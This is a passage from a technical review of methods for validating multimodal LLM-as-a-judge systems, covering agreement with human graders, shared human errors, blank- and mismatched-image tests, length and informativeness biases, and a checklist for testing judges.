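| Rank correlation with the combined human ranking | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Qwen3-Omni looks almost as good as a person and slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on pairwise agreement, but it is well below both on rank correlation. Random choices would score 50% on pairwise agreement and zero on rank correlation. Qwen3-Omni's improvement over chance is 81% as large as a human's on pairwise agreement but only 65% as large on rank correlation.

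This is partly because individual people grade inconsistently, which lowers every grader's agreement with them and hides some of the difference between good and mediocre graders. Comparing with the majority judgment instead removes much of that inconsistency, and Qwen3-Omni's shortfall grows from 4.1 to 6.7 points.

Kim and colleagues also excluded pairs on which a judge remained tied or changed its choice when they reversed the order. They calculated human agreement on the same pairs, which is fair, but the result doesn't cover the cases that the judge couldn't decide. They conclude that Qwen3-Omni is a reliable main judge, but their figures don't show that it could replace a person, even if 5 points of extra disagreement were acceptable. The extra disagreement they found was 4.1 points, which leaves less than one point for sampling error, and 60 edits are too few to estimate the difference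 that precisely.

*DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts grading individual items with ranking models. The benchmark tests AI agents that make charts and dashboards, and its judges apply detailed rubrics written by experts. On more than 3,000 rubric items from 210 tasks, human graders agreed with one another at a weighted kappa of 0.90. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human graders at 0.82.

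Relative to chance, the judge disagreed with the human graders nearly twice as much as they disagreed with one another (0.18 against 0.10). That is a large gap, even though many papers would call the judge's agreement score of 0.82 "almost perfect".

Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the agents in the same order as people did. Ranking them was much easier than grading individual items, because errors on single items partly cancel out and most of the agents were far apart. In a comparison of five agents, the judge's scores ranged from 13 to 44. GPT-4o, used as the judge instead, reversed one pair that Gemini 2.5 Flash had separated by only 0.3 points. Meng and colleagues therefore have good evidence that their judge can rank clearly different agents, but weaker evidence that it can replace an expert on a particular rubric item.

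### When people share an error

The main objection to all three tests is that a judge scores well by matching people, whether or not the people are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a judge that always gives the majority vote gets a perfect score on their measure. If the majority is wrong, a judge that gives the right answer scores lower than one that repeats the majority's mistake.

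Suppose all the graders overlook the same kind of visual detail and so get the same 10% of answers wrong. On the remaining answers, each grader makes independent mistakes 5% of the time. Two graders will then disagree on 8.6% of all answers. A perfect judge will disagree with each grader on 14.5%, so its individual equivalence index is 6 points and it fails a 5-point margin. A judge that overlooks the same detail and makes independent mistakes at the same rate has an index of zero, so it passes even though it is wrong on 14.5% of answers.

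This is a realistic size for a shared error, close to the 8% that Mañas and colleagues found in their hand-sorted sample.

Omar and colleagues report somewhat reassuring results on photographs with known labels. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed AltRA-Test. None of the other 36 passed. But the average person was right 94% of the time on these photographs, so matching people was nearly the same as being right.

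Another simulation used people who tended to make the same mistake. Judges that were more accurate than these people passed 100% of the time if the judges shared the tendency and 91% if they did not. The simulated people gave the true label at least half the time, so the simulation provides little evidence about questions that most people get wrong.

Ground truth that doesn't depend on the human graders is necessary when they are likely to make the same mistake, for example because they lack the expertise to read a medical image or a circuit diagram. It is also necessary for any claim that a judge is better than people.

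Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test for these cases, in which the true label replaces the labels of the remaining people and the allowance is zero. The winning rate is then the share of people the judge significantly outperforms, which an average can hide. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but outperforms only one of the three.

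When there is no independent evidence, the verdicts of an adjudicated expert panel can serve as the truth. The human graders compared with the judge must then come from outside the panel, because panel members helped produce the labels and would have an unfair advantage. If the panel may share a blind spot, experts with different training should re-examine the answers on which the judge contradicts a unanimous panel. They should also re-examine a random sample of the answers on which the judge and the panel agree, because an error made by both won't show up as a disagreement.

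## Testing whether the judge uses the image

A judge can agree with human graders as often as they agree with each other while barely using the image, because the text of an answer often predicts whether it is right. Weak models' answers tend to be clumsy as well as wrong, and general knowledge is enough to rule out many wrong answers without the image. A judge that relies on these cues does well on an ordinary test set but fails when a fluent, plausible answer contradicts the image.

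Models can answer many image questions from prior knowledge alone. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) removed the images from a set of ordinary open-ended image questions. Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy and InternVL3-9B about half, although both scored zero without images on a separate task that tests visual grounding. Judging is easier than answering the questions, as these models did, because a judge already has an answer to grade.

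Dividing the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them gives credit for guessing, so the same paper subtracts chance first:

blind retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

For one small model, two multiple-choice benchmarks had almost the same raw ratio, 0.83 and 0.85, but blind retention was 0.27 on one and 0.66 on the other. The same correction for chance works for judges. If a judge picks the better of two answers 80% of the time with the image and 70% without it, the raw ratio is 70/80, or 0.88. Chance is 50%, and subtracting it from both figures gives a blind retention of 20/30, or 0.67.

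A judge that accepts a visual error may have misread the image, or read it correctly and trusted the answer anyway. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They altered one visual detail in a correct answer, such as a colour or a count, and had judges compare the two versions. They also asked each judge a direct question about the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 30.5% of the comparisons wrong. In 14.0% of comparisons it also got the direct question wrong, but in 16.4% it answered the question correctly and still graded wrongly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, so the 16.4% may be somewhat too high. Judges did much better when the altered answer also contained bad reasoning, which they could detect from the text.

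### Nine changes and two measures

The usual tests keep the answer fixed and change another part of the judge's input. The score should fall if the change removes or contradicts the evidence, and stay the same if the change is harmless.

Lee, Park and Im ran nine tests of this kind on 26 judges in *MM-JudgeBias* (April 2026). Their 1,804 samples use images from 29 existing benchmarks, including photographs, documents, charts, app screens and medical scans. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three new questions for each image, and human reviewers picked the best one, with instructions to reject any question that a person could answer without the image. Three models then wrote the answers. In each test, each judge scored about 200 answers from 1 to 10, before and after the change.

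Two measures summarise the results. In both, y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change.

Bias-Deviation = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

Bias-Deviation applies when the score should fall, and excludes answers that originally scored 1. Suppose a judge gives an answer 9 with the image and 8 with a blank image. The score fell by 1 point out of a possible 8, so Bias-Deviation is 0.125. It would be 0.5 if the score fell to 5, and 1 if the score fell to 1.

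Bias-Conformity applies when the score should not change. If a harmless change lowered an answer's score from 9 to 8, Bias-Conformity would be 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. The table shows the average over all judges for each test, and higher is better on every test.

| What changes | Score should | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| A black image replaces the real one | Fall | 0.29 |
| The question is missing | Fall | 0.32 |
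| The question is missing and the image is black | Fall | 0.55 |
| An unrelated question replaces the real one | Fall | 0.98 |
| An unrelated image replaces the real one | Fall | 0.52 |
| The question gains a detailed description of the image | Hold | 0.86 |
| A text-only question gains an unrelated image | Hold | 0.91 |
| The image is rotated or mirrored, and its colours or sharpness change | Hold | 0.84 |
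| The image has the question or a keyword printed on it | Hold | 0.87 |

Judges nearly always marked an answer down when it didn't match the question. They were much worse at detecting a missing question or image.

The two measures have different baselines. A judge that never changes its score gets 0 on the first five tests and 1 on the last four. Lee and colleagues average all nine into an overall reliability score, which would be 0.44 for this judge. GPT-5.1's overall score of 0.62 is therefore only 0.18 above that baseline.

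Random variation also affects both measures. Judges' scores had an average variance of 0.8 between repeated runs. If the variation was roughly bell-shaped, two runs on identical input would differ by about a point. For an answer scored around 9, this difference alone would give a Bias-Conformity of about 0.87 and a Bias-Deviation of about 0.06. The results for harmless changes are close to these values, so much of the apparent instability could be noise. Anyone who runs these tests should score the unchanged input twice and use the difference as a baseline.

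### Blank and mismatched images

Judges differed most when the evidence was missing or wrong. The table gives Bias-Deviation for selected judges, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Judge | Blank image | Mismatched image | No question, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
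| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

GPT-5.1 got a perfect 1.00 when an unrelated question replaced the real one, so it compared the answer with the question carefully. But when it had neither a question nor an image, the scores it gave fell by only a fifth of the possible amount, which would take a 9 down to 7.4. GPT-4.1 mini got 0.05 on blank images, about what random variation would produce if the change had no effect on its grading.

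General ability doesn't explain the pattern. o3 was a strong reasoning model but did far worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Lee and colleagues suspect that differences in training are the reason. Larger models weren't reliably better either. The 7B version of LLaVA-Critic, an open model trained to grade answers, did better than the 72B version on both image tests.

In one example, the question was whether certain figures on a page from a 1971–72 financial report added up to the stated total. The researchers replaced the page with a picture of elephants. The judge noted that the picture was unrelated but treated this as irrelevant to the task. It graded the answer on whether its arithmetic was consistent, a test that invented figures could pass.

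A black rectangle is an obvious sign that something is wrong, so a harder test is to blur only the part of the image needed to answer the question. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* did this with 228 scientific figures, though it tested models answering questions, not judging answers. When asked about a blurred label that they couldn't infer from the rest of the figure, Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem 71% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 8%. The gap resembles the one between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges.

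### When a steady score is not a fault

Some answers can be checked from the text alone. In one blank-image example from *MM-JudgeBias*, the question is whether a building used for large-scale logistics is more likely to have a facade of textured brick or smooth metal panelling. The answer is smooth metal, which most people would guess without a photograph. Another question is what kind of angle BAC would be if BC were a diameter. The answer states that A lies on the circle and concludes, correctly by a theorem of geometry, that the angle is a right angle. If a judge gives either answer the same score without the image, the reason may be that the text is enough to show that the answer is plausible or true.

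Nobody has measured how many of the samples can be graded without the image. If a fifth can, a judge that kept its score on those and dropped to 1 on the rest would get 0.80. That could explain part of the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and a perfect result, but not GPT-5.1's 0.19. A practitioner can reduce the problem by first having a person grade the answers without the image, then keeping only those the person can't grade that way.

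It is also unclear what score a judge should give an answer it can't check, and the judges had to choose a number. Lee and colleagues therefore reran the tests on three judges with "N/A" as an option. GPT-5 mini chose "N/A" for 87% of the answers that came with neither a question nor an image, but for only 9% of those with a blank image and 4% of those with a mismatched one.

The researchers excluded these abstentions from the averages and found little change in the overall scores. But declining to grade is arguably the best response to missing evidence. If each abstention counted as a full fall, GPT-5 mini's result would rise from 0.34 to 0.89 with neither input, but only from 0.11 to 0.20 with a blank image. The forced choice therefore explains most of the failure with neither input, but very little of the failure with a blank image.

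The "harmless" image changes have a similar flaw, because they include mirroring the image, turning it upside down and shifting its colours. After mirroring, an answer that mentions "the man on the left" may be wrong, and a judge would then be right to lower its score. Even a small rotation can make an image harder to read. In the study of scientific figures, a 15-degree tilt lowered the quality of models' descriptions by 19 points out of 100 on average, while added noise made almost no difference. Re-saving the image or adding faint noise is safer.

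### Editing the image so that the verdict should change

A judge may react to a blank image only because it looks odd. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, avoided this problem when they tested nine judges. They took a written solution containing one false visual claim, for example that the tallest bar in a chart is blue, and edited the image to make the claim true. A judge that uses the image should change its verdict. Their grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after such an edit, minus the share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image.

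The newest judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was tested in August 2026 and had the highest average grounding score, 0.70, compared with 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results may not apply to models released since then.

The same judges also graded solutions with blank and mismatched images. The four proprietary general-purpose models changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it was mismatched. The four open general-purpose models changed 24% when the image was blank and 41% when it was mismatched. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that a strong reaction to a blank image shows that a judge is sensitive to whether an image is present, not to what the image contains.

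Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted much more to blank images than to mismatched ones in Khanbayov and Kurban's test (90% against 33%), but did the opposite in *MM-JudgeBias* (0.56 against 0.91 with reasoning). The choice of mismatched images may explain the difference. Khanbayov and Kurban took theirs from other items in their test, so the replacement could be a similar chart, while *MM-JudgeBias* used unrelated images such as the elephants. The two studies also measure different things, since one counts changed verdicts and the other measures how far scores fall. Swapping in an image of the same kind is the harder test, and is closer to the mistakes a judge has to catch.

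A judge may also get a low grounding score because it uses the image but misses the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend a second check, in which the judge sees the unedited image and scores a correct solution and a copy with one planted visual error. The check measures how often the correct solution scores higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 87% of the time on average, but only 72% on charts. Llama-3.2-Vision had a grounding score of zero on 22 questions about maps, yet scored the correct solution higher every time. Its scores changed after the edits, but rarely by enough to turn an acceptance into a rejection.

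If the two versions are equally plausible as text, a judge that ignores the image can't favour the correct one more than half the time, apart from luck. The researchers used this limit to identify six false alarms among 36 combinations of judge and dataset. In each, the grounding score was below 0.20, but the judge passed the second check more than half the time. Only two of the six are convincing on the published rates, because the other four rates lie between 51% and 58%, on samples of 16 to 104.

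The 50% limit can also be too strict, because ties count against the judge. Suppose the correct version scores higher in 40 of 100 pairs, the altered one scores higher in 20, and 40 are tied. The rate is 40%, but luck alone would produce a split of 40 to 20 only about once in 80 tests. It is better to compare wins with losses and report the ties separately.

Making the two versions equally plausible takes care. In the map questions, judges had to check the capital of a highlighted US state. At first the solution named the state, so a judge could spot the wrong capital without looking at the map. After the researchers removed the name, judges could still spot the error because the wrong capital was rarely among the multiple-choice options. The researchers found both problems because judges without the image were detecting almost every error. Anyone who plants errors should also test the judge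 without the image, in which case the correct version should win about as often as it loses. The errors can follow the categories in FOCUS, such as invented details and altered numbers.

Comparing accuracy with and without the image is simpler, but it can hide changes that cancel out. Zou and colleagues found that the image raised judges' accuracy by less than 5% on one benchmark. This could mean that few verdicts changed, or that many did but the new errors offset most of the corrections. The share of changed verdicts limits how much accuracy the image can add. If removing the image changes 10% of verdicts, the image adds at most 10 percentage points.

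### Invented details in descriptions of scientific figures

Planted errors are artificial, so it helps to check a judge on mistakes that models make on their own. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, from August 2026, did this for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The judge received each scientific figure, an expert's description of it, a checklist and the description to grade. Human annotators marked the same 120 descriptions, and the table compares how many descriptions the judge and the annotators flagged for each of four types of error.

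| Type of error | People | GPT-4o | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong number | 55 | 80 | 47 |
| Missing visual feature | 11 | 110 | 11 |
| Missing statement of the chart's purpose | 1 | 79 | 1 |

GPT-4o caught 2 of the 30 descriptions with invented content (7%). The sample is small, but the upper end of the 95% interval is only 21%. GPT-4o also reported missing visual features ten times as often as people did.

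A judge that worked mainly from the expert's description would produce this pattern, because comparing an answer with that description reveals omissions and wrong numbers more easily than invented details. The study didn't repeat the grading without the figure, so this explanation is untested. The study does show that supplying the image and asking the judge to report invented content isn't enough to make it do so.

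### Prompts that direct the judge to the image

Better instructions help somewhat. Lee and colleagues tried a prompt that had the judge set out its criteria and inspect the question, image and answer in turn before giving a score. GPT-5 mini's Bias-Deviation (higher is better) rose from 0.11 to 0.37 on blank images and from 0.18 to 0.40 on mismatched ones, but fell from nearly 1.00 to 0.85 on mismatched questions.

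*MJ1* (2026) has the judge describe the image before checking the claims in each answer. This raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on an image-editing test and 1.7 points on a multimodal reasoning test. Training can improve accuracy more. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a small open judge, on answers with altered visual details, and its error rate on their comparisons fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. In about half of the remaining errors, the judge still answered correctly when asked directly about the image.

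## Testing for a preference for long and detailed answers

A judge that makes little use of the image has to choose between answers based on their text, where length and detail are the easiest things to notice. Researchers first measured preferences for long and detailed answers in judges that grade only text.

### What text-only tests found

The 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences between answers, found that automated judges tend to prefer longer answers (length bias). Later results are less uniform. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) made 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A neutral judge should call each pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40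 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4's score reflects a net difference of only six pairs.

In 25 other pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one, and each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges on MT-Bench. The two papers used different answers, so a small length bias on one test doesn't show that a judge will ignore length on another.

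Soumik found a larger effect from formatting. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer in markdown, with headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose. Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. A test for length preference therefore has to keep the formatting constant.

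Position bias was at most 0.04, but it was measured on pairs of identical answers, where a judge can score zero by calling every pair a tie. Order may still matter when the answers differ. In *Tampered ML* (2026), a model compared original machine-learning research with a copy containing a planted flaw, and often picked the original in one order but not in the other. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that order barely affected models with extended reasoning, but it tested them on answering questions, not on grading.

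### When the more detailed answer is wrong

Zou and colleagues looked for similar preferences in judges that are given the image. Their image reliance score, the accuracy a judge gains from having the image, ranged from −1.0 to 4.0 percentage points across six judges and two benchmarks. GPT-4o matched the human choice in 66.5% of pairs from *MLLM-as-a-Judge* with the image and 65.5% without it.

They then had GPT-4o read each question and its two answers without the image and decide which answer was more informative. People had preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs and the less informative one in the other 32%. The researchers take the second group to be cases where the extra information was misleading. Informativeness bias is a judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. Length bias is calculated the same way, with the pairs grouped by whether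 people preferred the longer or the shorter answer.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the more informative answer is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 25.8 |
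| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 19.3 |

The overall accuracy depends on how many misleading pairs the benchmark contains. For GPT-4o, with 32% misleading pairs and then with 50%:

0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 26.3% = 66.4%

0.50 × 85.3% + 0.50 × 26.3% = 55.8%

The same judge looks moderately accurate on one mix and little better than chance on the other. Always choosing the more informative answer would be right 68% of the time on the original mix, which is better than any of the eight judges in the study. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.6%.

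In the same figures, GPT-4o chose the more informative answer 85.3% of the time when that answer was right and 73.7% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of less than 12 points.

As in the park bench example, a judge could do the task correctly itself and still choose the wrong answer. Llama 3.2 Vision correctly located a motorcyclist's cigarette in his mouth, but as a judge it preferred a long answer that located the cigarette in his right hand.

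### Separating detail from length

More informative answers are usually longer, so Zou and colleagues tried to remove the difference in length. They had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or rewording its content without adding information, and kept the pairs whose answers then differed in length by no more than five words. Informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that informativeness is the root cause of length bias.

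The experiment shows that length alone can't explain the preference, but the remaining 44.6 points may overestimate the effect of detail. Stretching an answer makes it repetitive, and a judge may reasonably mark it down for that. In the misleading pairs, the stretched answer is usually the correct one, so the penalty lowers the judge's accuracy. In the other pairs, it is usually the wrong one, so the penalty raises accuracy. Both effects increase the measured bias. Stretching both answers by the same proportion would have been a useful control.

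### Three assumptions behind the measure

The calculation treats the human preferences as correct. Suppose one label in ten is wrong at random. Errors would then make up about 23% of the misleading group and 4% of the other group, because the misleading group is smaller. A perfect judge would score 77% on the misleading pairs and 96% on the rest. This apparent bias of 19 points is about a third of the bias measured for GPT-4o, so random errors could inflate the measured bias but not account for all of it.

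Human errors may also favor detailed answers. Zou and colleagues found many mistakes in the benchmarks' labels and corrected them by hand before testing. In one case, people had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags to one that said there were too many to count, although the picture clearly shows far more. Errors like this hide the bias, because a judge that makes the same mistake gets credit for it. The corrections were necessary, but graders who didn't know the study's purpose would have been a better choice to make them than the researchers studying this bias.

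The measure also depends on GPT-4o's classification of which answer is more informative. People agreed with it on 91 of 100 pairs from one benchmark and 94 of 100 from the other (kappa 0.82 and 0.88). When GPT-4o is also the judge, the same preferences can affect both the grouping and the verdicts, which may inflate its measured bias. This can't be the main explanation for the bias, since Llama's was almost as large. But the instructions define informativeness to include helpfulness and relevance as well as depth and detail, so part of the bias may be a preference for answers that seem to give the user what they asked for.

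Finally, Zou and colleagues assume that an unbiased judge would do equally well on both groups. It might not, because the misleading pairs set accuracy against helpfulness and so may be harder. But difficulty alone would only push accuracy towards 50%, so an accuracy of 26% means the judge systematically chose the answer that people rejected.

The instructions to the judge may matter too. Zou and colleagues used a common prompt in which accuracy is one factor among several, including depth, creativity and level of detail. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 56% on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 pairs chosen to be difficult. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) report 79% for the same model on the English version of that benchmark. They told the judge to put correctness with respect to the image first and to avoid unsupported claims. The labels and perhaps the model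 settings also differed, so the prompt may explain only part of the gap. GPT-5 reached 82% under the same conditions, but that figure doesn't show how it did on the misleading pairs.

Even good instructions don't always work. Laskar and colleagues give an example in which one answer includes an invented inscription, "WATSON BOWL", on a park bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected the invention when the text was in English, but when the text was translated into French, it chose the answer with the inscription and gave the extra detail as its reason.

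### BIRCH, a remedy that corrects the answers first

One possible remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and use its answer as a reference. When Zou and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 26.3% to 31.8%. But accuracy on the other pairs fell, because the judge began to reject true details that its own short answer had left out. In one pair, it rejected an answer for correctly stating where a street sign was.

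Their own method, BIRCH, builds a reference that covers everything in both answers:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects the errors and removes unsupported claims, with a note explaining each removal. For example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact model can't be confirmed.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into one.
3. It compares the original answers with the merged version, with the image still available, and picks the better one.

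| GPT-4o's method | Overall accuracy | When the more informative answer is right | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

About two-thirds of the 9.3-point gain comes from the misleading pairs. Across all eight judges and both benchmarks, the gains ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 points, and the weakest models gained least. The first two steps take one extra call to the model. For a small open model, this roughly doubled the running time, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds per pair.

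Even after these steps, GPT-4o still does worse than chance on misleading pairs. Sometimes the correction fails. In one case, an answer gave 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million, and the error remained in the merged version. In another, the merged version was accurate, but the judge still chose the more informative of the two original answers.

Zou and colleagues also had GPT-5 score the merged versions for correctness. Those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.4, compared with 3.1 and 3.2 for the original answers. This is weaker support than it appears, because the merged version is usually the most informative of the three texts, and a judge with the bias under study would favour it regardless of its correctness.

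### Short correct answers against long wrong ones

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests length more directly with a benchmark, M-JudgeBench. It includes 1,610 pairs for this purpose, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to a visual reasoning question. In some pairs, the correct answer has long reasoning and the incorrect one has short reasoning, while in others the reverse is true. In a third kind, the correct answer has no reasoning, such as "Final Answer: X", and the incorrect one is fully argued. The table shows the share of pairs in which each judge chose the correct answer.

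| Judge | Correct answer has the longer reasoning | Correct answer has the shorter reasoning | Correct answer has no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 23% |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 72% | 47% | 21% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 77% | 42% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 34% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 61% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40% | 77% | 4% |

The first two columns show that length bias can go in either direction. GPT-4.1 strongly favours long reasoning, while Qwen3-VL-4B favours short reasoning. GPT-4o leans slightly towards the shorter answer here, although it had a length bias of 33 points towards the longer one in tests by Zou and colleagues. A length correction derived from one kind of question could therefore make verdicts worse on another. The judges may also have been responding to style rather than length, because all the long reasoning came from two models, Seed1.6-VL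 and GLM-4.5V.

The very low scores in the last column don't measure length bias alone, because the researchers built these pairs from questions that all their answering models had failed. A judge that also can't solve the question has no way to recognise the bare answer as correct, so it would be reasonable for it to prefer the answer that gives reasons. The best score on this test in the whole study, 36%, came from LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, a weak model that was close to guessing on most of the other tests. A fairer version would use only questions that the judge answers correctly when asked directly.

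### Charts, and two ways to measure position bias

Another paper called *Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) measured length and position bias in ten small open models that compared answers and captions about charts. LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed most often with the reference verdicts, but it also had the highest length bias, at 76, compared with 22 for the lowest. Choosing the most accurate judge can therefore mean choosing the one with the strongest preference for length.

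The reference verdicts came from GPT-4o and a larger version of LLaVA-Critic, not from people. If those two models also favour long answers, the smaller judges got credit for doing the same, and the true bias is larger than the study could detect. Two authors checked a sample of the reference scores, and their own scores differed from them by an average of 0.8 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, which is not very close.

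Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict in 36 to 79% of cases, depending on the judge. The figure for LLaVA-Critic-7B was 40%. Yet the 2026 study by Laskar and colleagues gives the same model a position bias of only 2 points on chart questions, using answers from the same two models. (The first figure also covers chart captions, and the second is an average over 25 languages.)

Most of this difference probably comes from how the two studies defined position bias. The earlier study counted verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped, while the later one subtracted the judge's accuracy in one order from its accuracy in the other. Counting changed verdicts is safer because the subtraction can miss the bias. If a judge always picks the first answer, and the better answer comes first in half the pairs, its accuracy is 50% in both orders. Its position bias is then zero by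 the later definition, even though every verdict changes.

All the image judges in these studies date from 2025 or earlier.

### Why telling the judge to ignore presentation can produce ties

Many evaluators tell the judge to ignore length and style. For the last step of BIRCH, Zou and colleagues used a prompt with the instruction that length should not influence the verdict, but GPT-4o still had a length bias of 20 points.

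Stronger instructions can cause a different problem, which Zhao and colleagues studied with text-only questions. One answer in each pair carried source labels and similar signs of evidence. When the content was otherwise the same, GPT-5.5 chose the labeled answer 86% of the time on one set of questions. The researchers then tried increasingly strict prompts, which eventually stopped the judges from choosing a worse answer because of its labels.

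They also tested 100 pairs with a real but moderate difference in quality. Both answers reached the right conclusion, but a step in the supporting evidence was missing or weaker in the answer with the labels. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. Under a prompt that told judges to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer in 71.5% of comparisons and called the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose it in only 2%.

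The judges could still tell right answers from wrong ones with at least 93% accuracy. But a complete explanation can look like a padded one, and a judge told to consider only correctness ignores completeness as well as padding. For an image question, such a judge could rate "a dog" and "a guide dog in a harness" as equally good descriptions even when the harness is plainly visible. Fewer biased verdicts are therefore not enough to show that a new prompt works. The evaluator also needs to check that the judge still picks the better answer when two answers really differ in quality.

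Zhao and colleagues recovered 97 to 100% of the correct choices from the three commercial judges with a two-step method. The judge first rewrites each answer as a neutral record of its conclusion, reasoning and missing support, and then compares the records. This costs more than five times as much as a single comparison. The first step also involves some judging, since the judge records what each answer leaves out.

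### A test to run on any judge

About 100 images are enough to check a judge for the preferences described here. For each image, write a question and a short answer that people have confirmed is correct. If a photograph shows a man with a closed umbrella, the question might be what he is holding and the answer "He is holding an umbrella." Then write three longer versions of each answer:

- **Padded:** two to three times as long, with no new facts
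- **True detail:** the answer plus something the image shows, such as the umbrella being closed
- **False detail:** the answer plus something the image contradicts, such as the umbrella being open, made as long as the padded version

*BabelJudge* (2026) pads answers by repeating sentences, which is easy to automate but makes the writing obviously worse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) has a model rewrite the solution at two to three times the length while keeping the same result. The text is more natural, but a person should check that the rewrite contains no invented details about the image. All versions should use the same plain formatting.

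The judge then compares the versions in pairs, with ties allowed.

| Comparison | Good verdict | What a bad verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer and an identical copy | Tie | Position bias |
| Short answer and padded version | Tie or short answer | Length bias |
| Short answer and true detail | True detail or tie | Excessive caution about extra information |
| Short answer and false detail | Short answer | Informativeness bias, length bias or a misread image |
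| Padded version and false detail | Padded version | Informativeness bias or a misread image |

A tester can show each pair in both orders and record how often the verdict changes. The last comparison is the most useful one because the two texts are equally long, so a preference for length can't explain a wrong choice. Asking the judge directly whether the umbrella is open or closed, as Park and colleagues did with their altered details, will show whether it misread the image.

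If the judge chooses the false detail in 30 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval runs from 22% to 40%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious fault but not to rank two judges that differ by a few points.

To test single-answer verdicts, the judge grades each version separately. It should accept the short, padded and true-detail versions equally often. The grading rules must state beforehand whether a false detail makes an otherwise correct answer incorrect.

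Anyone who already has answer pairs with human preferences can also run a check without writing new answers, by counting how often people preferred the longer answer. If they preferred it in 68% of pairs, a judge with 66% accuracy has done no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

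## Testing for a preference for the judge's own model family

The model that judges a benchmark is often also one of the models being tested, or comes from the same company as one of them. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency with answers from models that share a developer, a base model or training data with the judge.

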